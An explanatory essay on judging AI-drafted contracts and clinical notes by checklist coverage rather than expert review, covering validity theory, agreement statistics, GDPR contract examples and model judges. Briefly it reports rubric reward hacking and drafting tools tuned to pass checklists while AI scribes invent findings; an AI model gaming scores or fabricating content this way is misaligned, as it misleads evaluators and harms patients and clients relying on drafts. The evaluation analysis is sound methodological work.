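# Evaluating AI-drafted documents with checklists instead of expert review: what the measures can and cannot show

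## The kind of study in question, and how a score comes to mean something

Software built on large language models (AI systems that generate text) now drafts contracts, clinical notes, company policies and other working documents. Developers, buyers and regulators of this software need to know how good the drafts are. They can ask domain experts, people qualified and experienced in the relevant work, to read and grade them. Or they can list what each kind of document should contain and have someone mark each item as present or absent. Such a list is called a presence checklist, and the share of its items that appear in a document is the document's coverage.

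Many evaluations of drafting tools rely on coverage and include no expert grading. This is a reasonable way to save effort as long as readers understand that coverage directly measures only whether clauses are present. A clause can be present but incorrect, because it is untrue, unlawful or inconsistent with the facts of the case. Even a document whose clauses are all correct may be unfit for its purpose, because a competent professional would have to rewrite it before using it. Yet some studies publish coverage under the name "accuracy", and readers who see that word will usually assume that somebody checked the content.

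### The typical study, step by step

Suravarjhula, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Agent System for Rapid Statement of Work Generation*, followed the pattern closely. A statement of work sets out what a contractor will deliver, when, and on what terms. In their system, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes a draft, a second module looks for missing or weak legal clauses, and a third tidies structure and formatting. The team compared the system's drafts with those from online drafting tools and manual drafting, using the same project prompt throughout. Team members checked the drafts against a checklist of key legal clauses, such as scope, payment terms and confidentiality, and reported the share present as "accuracy". Their system scored 96%, the online tools 83% and manual drafting 78%.

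The team also recorded drafting time, which was under three minutes for their system, two minutes for the online tools, and five to seven days for the manual process. For usability, they judged how complete and ready each draft appeared, rating their own system "Very High" and the alternatives "Medium". They state that they used "no formal legal expert panel" for this comparison, and they do not give the number of drafts or checklist items behind the percentages. Elsewhere in the paper, Suravarjhula and colleagues report that legal experts compared generated documents with real ones and arrived at 81% "legal accuracy". The checklist gave a higher figure, which is hard to reconcile with this one. The team had engaged 20 legal professionals of varying experience to assess the generated documents against manually drafted ones, but the paper does not explain how they scored them.

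Other studies change one part of the design and keep the rest. In *W-RAG*, Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026) tested a system for business documents, such as policies and due diligence reports, on 100 written briefs. A practitioner lists the minimum elements for each type of document, and a model judge (a language model that scores documents) checks whether they are present. In *In With the Old*, Lauritsen and Westermann (2026) had a model repair flawed legal texts written for the experiment, and scored the results themselves. All five letters to a landlord met the listed requirements, as did four of five sale contracts but only one of five employment contracts, where a template fixed the wording. They checked separately for invented facts and found none in the 15 texts. Keeping the two scores separate was a sound choice, because a single combined percentage would have hidden that the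 employment contracts missed requirements but contained no invented facts.

Medical studies use more varied terms for what they measure. A randomised pilot, *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary*, measured the proportion of predefined screening items present in patients' records and accurately called it "documentation completeness". A single reviewer scored every record once, using checklists that nobody had validated externally, and patients and physicians rated their acceptance of the software on seven-point scales. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports 86.6% for accuracy across 494 notes written by an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. This figure is the share of notes that the clinicians using the scribe rated four or five out of five for accuracy. It reflects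 users' satisfaction rather than coverage or independent grading, so it is not comparable with the 96% from the contract study, which is based on a count of clauses.

Evaluations of tools already in use also focus mostly on time and satisfaction. Ekstrom's *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics. Five systematically measured efficiency and clinician satisfaction, and none made a structured comparison of AI-written and human-written notes. Ekstrom picked the six as illustrations, so they don't show how common this pattern is across the field, but the Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care* also concludes that most evaluations stop once they have documented time savings.

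### Why researchers leave the experts out

The most obvious reason to use checklists instead of expert review is cost. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours. Even at one hour per note, a test of 100 notes could cost $50,000. Expert review is also slow. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on work tasks from a range of occupations, practitioners compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The public part of the test has 220 tasks, so one comparison per task takes more than 220 hours of professional time, and a developer who changes the model has to repeat the process.

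Experts often disagree when they grade the same work. The graders in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts reviewed each excerpt of technical documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper calls this too low for strong conclusions. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study, compared an AI system's output with and without added instructions. The average difference in expert ratings of overall quality was 0.39 points, but the two experts differed from each other by an average of 0.67 points, more than the effect the study was trying to detect.

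A more principled argument for checklists, made by Dhulipala and colleagues, is that a business document, unlike a quiz question, has no single right answer to compare it with, and a list of mandatory elements gives the scorer something definite to look for. This is a fair reason to use a checklist as a test of minimum content, but it does not explain how a count of elements could stand in for a judgement about what they contain. Disagreement among experts does not show that a checklist can replace their judgement either. Raters tend to agree more about whether a confidentiality clause exists than about whether it is a good one, because the first question is easier.

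### What happens when the figures justify a purchase

A loosely named percentage does limited damage in a research paper but can do more in procurement. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) provides a well-documented example. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy AI scribes. In the first round, vendors attested that their products met certain requirements, including that they generated comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators awarded up to 530 points, of which 20 (about 4%) were for the accuracy of the notes and 159 were for a domestic presence in Ontario. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy, system security and bias controls and still earn up to 437 points, when the pass mark was 371.

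Medical professionals did read the notes in this case. Each vendor ran the same two simulated consultations through its product, and the evaluators found errors in the output of all 20 approved vendors. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, including "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test. The scoring scheme gave these expert findings too little weight to affect the outcome.

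Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, objected to the audit in comments to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He said that it tested products from 2024, which better ones have since overtaken, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the note. He has a point about the age of the products, so the error counts should not be read as rates for current scribes. His argument about clinician review is weaker, because the Auditor General of Ontario noted that doctors had guidance to check the notes but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

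Evaluators in English social work also tend to measure what is easy to count. A study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on 39 social workers across 17 councils and found that councils were evaluating AI note-taking tools on efficiency, not on their effects on people in care. One of its researchers, Lara Groves, told Local Government Lawyer that "delivering time savings is not necessarily the same thing as delivering public benefit". Her colleague Parker (2026) accepts in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could free considerable time for direct contact, but warns of serious consequences if staff do not review the output properly.

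### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Psychologists and educational testers have argued for decades over what justifies drawing a conclusion from a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity is a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations people place on scores and the actions they take because of them. He rejected the idea that validity is a property of the test, as in the familiar textbook definition that a test is valid if it measures what its makers intended. He applied his account to portfolios, work samples and the quality of artistic products as well as examinations, so it can also cover a drafted contract. On this view, a presence checklist can be judged valid only for a stated conclusion, and the same coverage figure can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another.

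The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this into a procedure, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning. The researcher first writes out every step of inference from the score to the final claim (the interpretation or use argument), then examines whether evidence supports each step (the validity argument). Broader claims need more evidence.

Applied to the statement-of-work study, the chain runs roughly as follows:

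1. The checklist marks are right, so these drafts contain 96% of the listed clauses.
2. Drafts for other projects would contain about as many.
3. The clauses present are legally correct and suit the project.
4. A lawyer could use the draft with little editing.
5. A firm that adopts the system will reduce its legal risk.

The team's review supports step 1, if one trusts developers to score their own product. The support for step 2 is weak because the comparison used one prompt. The checklist provides no evidence for steps 3 and 4, and the closest the paper comes is the 81% figure, whose scoring is unexplained. Yet the abstract claims step 5, presenting the results as showing that the system can reduce legal risks.

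Messick described two ways a score can fail to support its interpretation. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the measure is too narrow and omits something important about the construct, the testers' word for the quality they want to measure. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports interviews with four practising lawyers about how they review another lawyer's work, which give an idea of what a clause count omits. One does something close to a presence check: if there are five exceptions, the answer should include all five. Another compares the answer with the contract sentence by sentence. A third checks whether the answer addresses the question, then reads through the citations to check that it is factually correct, and only then looks for anything missing. Four interviews cannot establish how the profession works, but a checklist reproduces only part of what these lawyers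 described.

The opposite failure is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of interest. Messick called one form of this irrelevant easiness, where something in the task lets a candidate score well without having more of the ability being tested, as when a reading test happens to use a passage the pupil already knows. The system built by Suravarjhula and colleagues probably had this kind of advantage. Its prompts listed the required sections, and one of its modules searched drafts for key clauses such as confidentiality, which is much the same as what the checklist later counted. Some of its 13-point lead over the online tools may therefore reflect a close match between the system and the checklist. Users do want those clauses in the document, so the advantage is irrelevant only when the 96% is taken as a sign of general legal quality.

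Weak validity evidence is also a problem outside drafting tools. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether, across 56 benchmarks, tests that claim to measure the same thing agree and tests of different things give different results. Medical education has the problem too, although the field has known the theory for much longer. *What counts as validity evidence?* (2014) reviewed 217 studies validating simulation-based assessments and found that 24% referred to no validity framework and fewer than 10% presented evidence about the consequences of using the scores.

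### Reliability, and how to correct agreement for chance

Reliability is the extent to which repeated scoring, or scoring by different raters, gives the same result. It is easy to mistake for validity. Suppose two paralegals check 20 contracts for a clause limiting the supplier's liability, and both find it in all 20. But in each contract, the clause excludes a liability that the local statute does not allow to be excluded, so a court would strike it out. The scoring is perfectly reliable, but the conclusion that the contracts protect the supplier is false. More raters would not help, because they too would only check whether the clause is present.

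Poor reliability still does harm of its own, because scores that change with the rater cannot support much of anything. Researchers therefore report agreement, and the raw percentage flatters them: two people who tick "present" nearly every time will agree often even if neither reads the document. Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

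A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 checklist items present and 10 absent. They both say "present" on 84 items and both say "absent" on 4, so observed agreement is 0.88. If they had assigned the same numbers of marks at random, they would both have said "present" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "absent" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If each rater had instead marked half the items present, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 88% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

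The drop from 0.76 to 0.33 comes entirely from how lopsided the marks are, and the effect is more extreme in some real data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 points, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and some prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected by lopsided marks. AC1 for the same judgements was 0.81. *LP-Eval* (2026) used AC1 because its annotators had marked only 5 of 200 generated legal propositions invalid, and it reported a value of 0.96.

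The two coefficients rest on different assumptions about how raters guess, and neither is the true one. With so few negative marks, there is little evidence about whether raters can recognise a fault. Checklist studies of good drafting tools routinely have this problem. Two raters who each mark 96% of items present would agree on about 92% of them by chance, so 92% agreement would not show that either could spot a missing clause. It is useful to publish the four counts behind the percentage: items both raters marked present, items both marked absent, and, for each rater, items only that rater marked present. Readers can then calculate either coefficient and see how many absences the raters had to find.

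## What a checklist of required items measures

Coverage is the percentage of listed items that are present. Someone first has to choose and word the items, then decide how much credit to give a partly satisfied item and how many documents to score. These choices can change the percentage considerably even if the documents stay the same.

### Two drafts of a data-processing contract

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, contains a convenient short list. Organisations often have another firm handle personal data for them, as when a university sends staff records to a payroll company. The law calls the university the controller and the payroll company the processor. Article 28(3) requires a contract between them and names eight things, lettered (a) to (h), that it must oblige the processor to do:

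- (a) process the data only on the controller's documented instructions
- (b) bind the people who handle the data to confidentiality
- (c) take the required security measures
- (d) respect the conditions for engaging another processor
- (e) help the controller respond when people exercise their data rights
- (f) help the controller with its own duties on security, data breaches and impact assessments
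- (g) delete or return the data when the service ends
- (h) supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits

Suppose a drafting tool produces two contracts. Draft A has a clause on each of the eight points, but its clause on point (d) lets the processor appoint subcontractors without notifying the controller or getting its authorisation. Draft B has no clause on point (h) but is otherwise sound. A scorer who checks only whether each topic appears gives Draft A 8 out of 8 (100%) and Draft B 7 out of 8 (87.5%).

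Draft A appears to comply with Article 28(2) but breaches it. The article forbids a processor to engage another processor without the controller's prior written authorisation, which may be specific or general. Even under a general authorisation, the processor must announce changes of subcontractor so that the controller can object. The clause would therefore breach the article even if signing Draft A counted as general authorisation, as the processor's lawyer could argue.

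Neither draft complies as it stands, and a lawyer could fix either by working on one clause. Draft B's score sheet shows which clause to add, but Draft A's has eight ticks and gives no sign that a clause needs fixing.

Stricter wording of the item would have exposed the problem. Draft A passes if the scorer asks "Does the contract deal with subcontractors?" and fails if the scorer asks "Does the contract forbid subcontracting without the controller's written authorisation?" *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (Amaral, Azeem and colleagues, 2022) uses the stricter wording. One of its examples shows how easily a sentence on the right topic can be mistaken for one that meets the requirement. A sentence about having written agreements with subcontractors scored 0.52 against the authorisation item on a zero-to-one measure of similarity in meaning,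 although it does not satisfy the item. A sentence naming the controller scored 0.02 against the item on the controller's identity, which it does satisfy.

Language models can make the same mistake. In an example from *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), a model labeled a company compliant because the company had publicly disclosed its outsourcing arrangements, but did not account for the rule's conditions on timing.

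When a checklist item is worded strictly, marking it present comes closer to showing that the clause is correct. But the scorer then has to interpret the clause, which takes more legal knowledge and leaves more room for disagreement. Much of the reason for using a checklist was to avoid these problems.

### Weights, all-or-nothing rules and marks for correctness

Scorers can also change how they turn the marks into a result. Here is how the two drafts do under five rules:

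| Scoring rule | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coverage | 100% | 87.5% |
| Coverage, with the audit item counting double | 100% | 77.8% |
| Every item must be present | Pass | Fail |
| Items earn a mark only if correct | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Items earn a mark only if correct, with the subcontractor item counting triple | 70% | 90% |

A weighted score is the total weight of the items present divided by the total weight of all the items. Draft A contains every item, so it scores 100% whatever the weights are, as long as the scorer checks only for presence. Weights are useful when documents omit clauses of different importance. *CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) compares methods of drafting data-sharing agreements. In finance agreements written by the model Mistral-7B, the standard method and the paper's own method both covered 74.57% of the list. Across the finance agreements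 as a whole, the standard method typically left out such things as the legal basis for sharing and the rules on cross-border transfers, while the paper's method mostly left out administrative items such as the data format. An unweighted score counts these omissions equally.

Amaral and colleagues used an all-or-nothing rule. Their list has 26 mandatory and 19 optional items, and their software marks an agreement non-compliant if it fails any mandatory item, while a missing optional item only produces a warning. This suits the law, since a contract with seven of the eight required points still doesn't comply. But the verdict shows little about how far a document falls short, because an agreement that fails one mandatory item gets the same result as one that fails ten. Of the 54 real agreements they collected, 34 met the item on authorising subcontractors, 35 the item on audits and only 15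 the item on helping the controller to keep processing secure, so at most 15 could have passed.

Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. The duty to announce changes of subcontractor, for instance, applies only if the controller has given general authorisation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) describes two privacy policy checkers that handle such requirements differently. AutoCompliance checks whether a policy contains the provisions in one article of the GDPR. PolicyChecker separates disclosures that every policy must contain from those that depend on context, such as naming the recipients of data if the company shares any. An item that does not apply should be removed from the checklist for that document, because marking it absent penalises the draft unfairly and marking it present gives undeserved credit.

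Checklist items can also receive partial credit. Amaral and colleagues discuss a clause that promises help with reporting data breaches but does not say who should receive the report. They consider the requirement partly satisfied, and their software records the share of a requirement's key elements that it finds in a sentence.

The biggest change is to give a mark only when the content is correct. The checklist then becomes a rubric, a scoring guide that covers quality as well as presence. The scorer needs to know the law or the facts of the case. Draft A loses its perfect score and ties with Draft B. Weighting the items can separate the two drafts, as the last row of the table shows, but someone has to decide that an unlawful subcontracting clause matters three times as much as a missing audit clause.

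### Where the items come from

Even a checklist taken from a statute requires interpretation. Article 28(3) of the GDPR has eight lettered points, but its opening also requires the contract to set out the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data, the categories of people concerned, and the controller's rights and obligations. A contract could omit all of these and still score 8 out of 8 on a checklist of the lettered points.

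To build a fuller list, Amaral and colleagues read Article 28 and the articles it refers to, then refined their items with three legal experts in 46 hours of sessions. Two of the 26 mandatory items, on the identity and contact details of each party, are not explicitly required by the GDPR but were included because lawyers at the firm Linklaters strongly recommended them. The 19 optional items come from good drafting practice.

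Two coverage scores are comparable only if they use the same list, because the length of the list affects the score. Amaral and colleagues split point (h) into one item on supplying information and another on audits, so Draft B, which lacks the clause, would miss two items. If it met every other item, it would score 92.3% on the 26 mandatory items and 95.6% on all 45, compared with 87.5% on the eight lettered points. Researchers who reuse a list may also shorten it. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) notes that a later dataset covers only 20 of these 45 requirements for compliance detection.

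Medical checklists often take their items from professional guidelines, which reflect the purposes of the people who wrote them. The British guideline on operation notes discussed below was developed from past litigation claims and feedback from the health service's lawyers, so it is likely to favour details that matter when a patient sues.

Lists from statutes and guidelines apply to every document of a kind. An expert can instead write a list for one particular case, containing, for example, the symptoms, test results and decisions that came up in a consultation. This takes longer, but each item then has a known right answer, so the scorer can check whether it is correct as well as whether it is present. Developers also have language models write lists, which raises the separate question of whose standards the items represent.

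### Ninety marks from one operation

*When Precision Meets Penmanship* (Robinson and Aggarwal, 2023) was an early study of this kind, using GPT-4. It is too old to show what current models can do, but it is still a useful example of scoring because Robinson and Aggarwal published the documents in full. They gave ChatGPT a short summary of a keyhole appendix removal and asked it three times for an operation note. They scored the notes against guidance from Getting It Right First Time, an organisation that works with Britain's National Health Service on documentation. They left out four of the guidance's 34 items, including the consent process and the surgeon's signature, because hospitals may record these elsewhere or they did not suit a digital note.

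The notes scored 23, 23 and 25 out of 30, an average of 78.8%, which Robinson and Aggarwal correctly call coverage. They compare this with earlier audits in which surgeons' own notes met 56.1% to 66% of similar guidelines from the Royal College of Surgeons. Those audits used different lists, so the comparison is rough.

Some of the marks are generous. All three notes got credit for the names and grades of the surgeons, although each had only a bracketed placeholder. Two marks for the anaesthetist and one for the date were also given for placeholders. All three notes got credit for the volume of fluid used to wash out the abdomen, but none gives a volume. Marking these nine entries absent would reduce average coverage to 68.9%. The placeholders are defensible if the note is a template, because a surgeon can fill in a name in seconds, but the missing volume is harder to excuse.

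Other marks were for details that ChatGPT had made up. The summary did not mention the gas pressure inside the abdomen, but two notes list it as 15 mmHg and the third as 12 mmHg. In one note, the surgeon enters the abdomen by the Hasson technique, which uses a small open incision, and in the other two the surgeon uses a Veress needle. These entries all received marks, although they cannot all be right because the three notes describe the same operation.

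The checklist did reveal gaps, which is its proper use. None of the notes recorded the table's tilt, the location of the appendix, any images taken or whether the patient had a urinary catheter. After Robinson and Aggarwal added these details to the prompt, ChatGPT included them.

The study marked three notes on 30 items each, but the resulting 90 marks are not 90 independent observations. All three notes came from one prompt about one patient, so it is unsurprising that 25 of the 30 items got the same mark in every note. More notes on that patient would show how consistent ChatGPT was on this case, but very little about how it would handle other cases.

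Items within a document are also related. A tool that misreads a brief or cuts its output short will lose several items at once. Ten drafts with 20 items each are therefore a sample of ten documents, even though they yield 200 marks. Statisticians estimate how many independent marks such a sample is worth with this formula:

effective number of marks = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of documents, m is the number of items in each, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike the marks within a document are, with 0 meaning no more alike than marks from different documents. If ρ is 0.3, the 200 marks provide about as much information as 30 independent marks. For a tool with 90% coverage, the 95% margin of error grows from about ±4 percentage points to about ±11. The simplest remedy is to calculate coverage for each draft separately and report how much the ten figures vary.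 If several drafts come from the same brief, the brief should be the unit of analysis.

### When most errors are omissions

The strongest evidence in favour of checklists comes from a study that checked whether items were correct, not just present. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), Kernberg, Gold and Mohan used 14 consultations in which trained actors played patients. Two clinical experts listed the key elements of each consultation from its transcript and storyboard. ChatGPT-4 then wrote three notes per transcript, 42 in all, and two raters marked each element as correctly included, missing or wrong. They also counted additions, meaning information in the notes that was not in the transcript.

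Each case had an average of 23.6 errors. Omissions made up 86.3% of them, additions 10.5% and incorrect facts 3.2%. Among errors on listed elements, omissions outnumbered incorrect facts by about 27 to one. A scorer who checked only whether each listed element was present would have found nearly all of the errors on those elements, and could have done so with less medical knowledge.

The 86% may not apply to other tools. A checklist prompts the rater to look for every possible omission, but no item corresponds to an addition, so the rater finds additions only by comparing the note with the transcript. The method may therefore be somewhat better at finding omissions. The mix of errors also depends on the software and the task. For example, the wrong drug names in Ontario's tests of AI scribes would have passed a check for whether the note listed a medication.

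The counts also do not reflect severity. One note left out a patient's lack of appetite. Another left out the recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital. Both are omissions, but the second could be a critical error, one serious enough on its own to make the whole note harmful.

The results also show why the number of cases matters more than the number of marks. The average number of errors ranged from 5.7 in one case to 64.7 in another. ChatGPT-4 got 53% of elements right in all three versions of a note, but the figure ranged from 22% to 79% across cases. Nearly 30% of elements were right in only one or two versions. A study that used a single note from one of the easy consultations could have reported a far better result.

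### A model judge for data-sharing agreements

Scoring every item by hand is slow when a developer wants to compare many versions of a system, so Kumar and colleagues automated the scoring. They were testing CA-RAG, a variant of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents and gives them to a language model as it writes. Ordinary retrieval looks for passages that resemble the request. CA-RAG adds search terms for what the section has to contain. For a section on transferring financial data to third parties, for example, it also searches for retention periods and incident response. The team used CA-RAG with three small open-weight models to draft agreements in health, finance and education.

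Their model judge, GPT-4o-mini, works through a fixed list of questions about the agreement. For each question, the auditing software selects the passages most likely to contain the answer, and the judge returns a yes or no with supporting text. They define coverage as:

ClauseCov(y) = (1/m) × Σⱼ I[answered(qⱼ, y) = 1]

In this formula, y is the agreement, m is the number of questions, and qⱼ is the jth question. I is 1 if the judge finds that the agreement answers the question and 0 if not. The result is the usual ratio of items present to items listed, where an item counts as present if the agreement answers the question. If one of the questions asked how the processor may appoint subcontractors, Draft A would get the point because it gives a clear answer, even though that answer is unlawful.

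Kumar and colleagues compared the judge's coverage figures with a manual assessment. The correlation (Pearson's r) was 0.967, and the figures differed by 2.63 percentage points on average. The average difference is more informative here, because a judge that always scored ten points too high would still correlate perfectly with the manual scores, but its average error would be ten points. The published percentages are consistent with a list of 38 questions, on which 2.63 points is one question per agreement.

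The judge did less well at ranking agreements, with a correlation between the two rank orders (Spearman's ρ) of 0.777. A few unusually high or low scores can pull Pearson's r above Spearman's ρ. The paper does not state how many agreements the team checked by hand, but its reported p-value of 0.003 for the rank correlation corresponds to about 12 agreements.

This is reasonable evidence that the judge can replace a person in counting answered questions in agreements like these. It does not show whether the answers are lawful or suit the parties, or whether these are the right questions, because the manual assessment used for comparison was also an estimate of coverage.

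The team then ran an ablation, a test that removes or moves one part of a system to see what that part contributes. They compared CA-RAG, which used the requirements in both the search and the prompt for writing the text, with a version that used ordinary retrieval and put the requirements only in the prompt.

| Version | Coverage | Automated compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 75.9% | 0.6571 |
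| Requirements in the writing prompt only | 78.7% | 0.6683 |
| CA-RAG | 77.8% | 0.6726 |

Putting the requirements in the prompt gave the highest coverage but not the highest compliance score. The compliance score combines five automated measures: coverage, clause compliance, the range of provisions, signs of unfair terms, and agreement with policies in the field. Kumar and colleagues take the geometric mean of the five (the fifth root of their product), so a low value on any one pulls down the overall score.

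A plausible explanation is that a model told to include a clause will write one whether or not it has material to base it on. Kumar and colleagues observe that prompting alone cannot reliably recover clauses that the retrieved evidence does not support. If this explanation is right, some of the extra coverage consists of clauses with little evidence to support them. This remains uncertain because the coverage gap of 0.9 points amounts to about a third of a question per agreement, and the manual check did not cover the other four measures in the compliance score. The two automated measures rank the systems differently, and the experiment does not establish which ranking a lawyer would choose.

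The paper also reports an overall "reliability" score, which is a weighted average of compliance (70%) and similarity to a reference agreement (30%). It does not measure the consistency of repeated scoring. CA-RAG scored higher on it than the prompt-only version, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.0006 to 0.0203).

The study did not include a blind expert review, in which graders would score the finished agreements without knowing which system wrote each one. Domain experts did rate generated sections, but the team used those ratings to train an optional stage that polishes the prose. Kumar and colleagues recommend such systems as drafting aids, not as a substitute for expert legal review.

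### Conclusions that coverage can support

Coverage is good evidence about omissions if the list is sound and the scorer can recognise when something is missing. Lauritsen and Westermann tested the second condition. Before their model repaired the 15 flawed legal texts, it had to compare each one with a list of requirements and generate questions to the user about whatever was missing. The researchers had written the texts and noted the flaws, so they knew what it should find. Its questions covered every missing element in 14 of the 15 texts. In the other, a sale contract, it missed that the date of sale may differ from the date of delivery.

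The model was less successful at repairing the texts, especially the employment contracts. The paper appeared online in October 2026 but describes work done with GPT-4o for a 2025 workshop, so current models would probably do better on both tasks.

The score of 14 out of 15 does not reflect false alarms. The model often asked about items that were not on the list, such as whether the landlord had replied to an earlier message. These questions did little harm, and some were sensible. But a program that queried everything would also find every omission, so such a test should report unnecessary queries as well as the gaps found.

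Coverage also works well for detecting regressions, meaning faults that a new version of a tool introduces. The developer runs both versions on the same briefs, scores the drafts with the same list and looks at which items have disappeared. If drafts that used to contain an audit clause no longer do, the developer can see that something has gone wrong without asking a lawyer. The comparison should be item by item, because the total can stay the same while the missing items change. Robinson and Aggarwal's first two notes both scored 23, but the first lacked the anaesthetist's name and the second lacked the estimated blood loss.

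A high score can establish compliance when a rule requires only that an item be included. Lawyers sometimes disagree about which rules are like this. A contract that copies out points (a) to (h) of Article 28(3) word for word would have full coverage. But A&L Goodbody's *EDPB provides guidance on requirements of data processing contracts* (2021) reports that guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, warn against merely restating the article. The Board wants specific information about how the parties will meet the requirements. Novovic objects that it has no legal basis for asking for this. If he is right, a checklist could largely settle whether the copied clauses comply. Otherwise, someone has to read the contract with the actual processing in mind.

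Technical formats require less interpretation, but a list of required fields can still leave out necessary checks. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models generate 400 data files for digital battery passports, the records of a battery's materials and performance that EU rules require. They scored "regulatory compliance" by whether the required fields were present and complete, pooling the output of repeated runs. The models scored at or near 100%. But when each file was put through a validator, which also tests whether the fields are consistent and correctly arranged, 13 files (3.2%) passed every check. Conformity to the basic file format was 98% when the prompt added only the text of the regulation, and 5% when it added an annotated version, a full template and further instructions.

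## Why a document can pass the checklist and still be bad

Anyone who moves from "the listed items are present" to "the document is good" relies on five premises, usually without stating them:

1. The list contains everything that matters.
2. An item that is present is correct.
3. The marks can be added up, because no single fault ruins the document.
4. The document contains nothing harmful besides the listed items, and no passage contradicts another.
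5. Nobody steered the drafting tool towards the list.

Steering can do harm because the other four premises are only roughly true, and a tool tuned to the checklist is especially likely to produce documents for which they fail.

### Qualities the list leaves out

Using a checklist to judge a contract's overall quality assumes that the qualities the checklist omits tend to accompany those it includes. This is a reasonable assumption about people. A lawyer who remembers the notice period and the cap on liability has probably also chosen sensible figures and written clearly. The assumption is less safe for language models, which can produce a full set of headings and standard clauses even when the content under them is poor.

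In *AnalystBench*, Pham, Wang and colleagues had models write 20 kinds of professional report from large document collections and scored the results with checklists that experts had validated. Expert reviewers found the reports well grounded in their sources but weak in clarity, quantitative precision and giving readers something they could act on. A report can satisfy an item such as "states the main risks" and still have all of these weaknesses.

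A document's faults are even harder to list than its virtues. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a rubric can name the facts an answer should contain, but hardly all the ways it could mislead or ramble. They had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items written for 500 prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check whether claims are true or unwanted content is absent carried 8.6%. The imbalance was smaller but still large on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote, where the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

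### Items that are present but wrong

The study of consultation notes by Kernberg and colleagues is the best evidence for assuming that the items present in a document are correct. It found about 27 omissions for every wrong fact, but the model only had to condense a transcript it was given. *ExpertLongBench*, a benchmark first released in 2025, has harder tasks. Its 1,050 cases cover 11 tasks in nine fields, and the tasks include summarising legal cases, writing clinical notes and condensing company reports. Domain experts designed or validated a rubric for each task.

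The scoring software, CLEAR, takes the rubric's items one at a time and extracts what the model's text contains on each. It does the same for a reference text, and a model judge then compares the two entries in both directions. Precision is the share of items for which the reference contains everything in the model's entry. Recall is the share for which the model's entry contains everything in the reference. The final score, F1, combines the two:

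F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if precision is 40% and recall is 20%, F1 is about 27%. F1 is closer to the lower figure, so a model cannot score well just by writing enough that some of it matches.

The original results are for 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. The models' texts covered more than 67% of the rubric items, but the best average F1 was 26.8%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. An item that matches in both directions counts towards both precision and recall, so at most about 27% of items can have matched fully. Many items were therefore present but did not agree with the expert reference.

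Some of those mismatches may be harmless. A lawyer could summarise a case well but choose different details from the reference, and the summary would score lower under CLEAR. Even so, *ExpertLongBench* describes the content as "far from correct". Coverage and F1 rose together on most tasks, but the overall correlation was weak, so coverage was a poor guide to which texts were better. For summaries of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, fuller coverage went with lower F1. The paper explains that the layout of these reports suggests to a model what to cover, but not which details matter most to investors and other stakeholders.

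A newer version, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, tests 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best F1, at 33.4%. Google has since released Gemini 4, so current tools may score higher.

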